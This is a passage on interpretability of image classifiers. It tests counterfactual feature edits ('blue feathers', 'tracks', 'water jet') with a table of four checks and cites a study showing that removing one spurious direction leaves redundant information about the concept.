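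A counterfactual about a hidden feature must pass several checks before it counts as evidence of what a network uses. The table applies four of these checks to the main examples.

| Check | Blue feathers | "Tracks" | Water jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the name match what the edit changes? | The name comes from example photographs, with no edited picture to confirm it | Only after a person corrected the automatic name | Yes, the jet appears or vanishes |
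| Are the edited activations natural? | Not tested | The coefficient stays in range, but the whole vector may not | The coefficient stays in range, but the whole vector may not |
| Does the real classifier change its label for a generated picture? | No picture | Yes, 40 verified flips | Yes, 92 verified flips |
| Does the feature predict errors on real photographs? | Not tested | Hardly, with one error among 17 passenger cars with tracks | Yes, accuracy was lower without a jet |

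The last row matters because a classifier can respond to an edit even when the edited feature rarely affects its ordinary decisions. The classifier can label a generated picture of an empty track "freight car", but in real photographs the passenger car itself usually seems to affect the label more than the track does.

A network can also use a concept even when a single edit doesn't reveal it. Bender and colleagues removed the spurious direction from the encoder's vectors and retrained a linear classifier on them. This eliminated 22.6% of the errors for blond hair, compared with 70.6% when they retrained the same type of classifier on edited pictures. They explain that the encoder spreads a concept over several redundant directions, so information about it remains after one is removed. An answer that stays the same without one feature is therefore not evidence that the network ignores the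 concept.

To support a claim about the network's own features, researchers would have to edit the activations at one of the classifier's layers, generate an image from the result, and run that image through the classifier. If the new image shifts that layer's activations mostly along the edited direction, the visible change corresponds to the hidden feature. If the shift is mostly in other directions, the named feature does not explain any change in the label.
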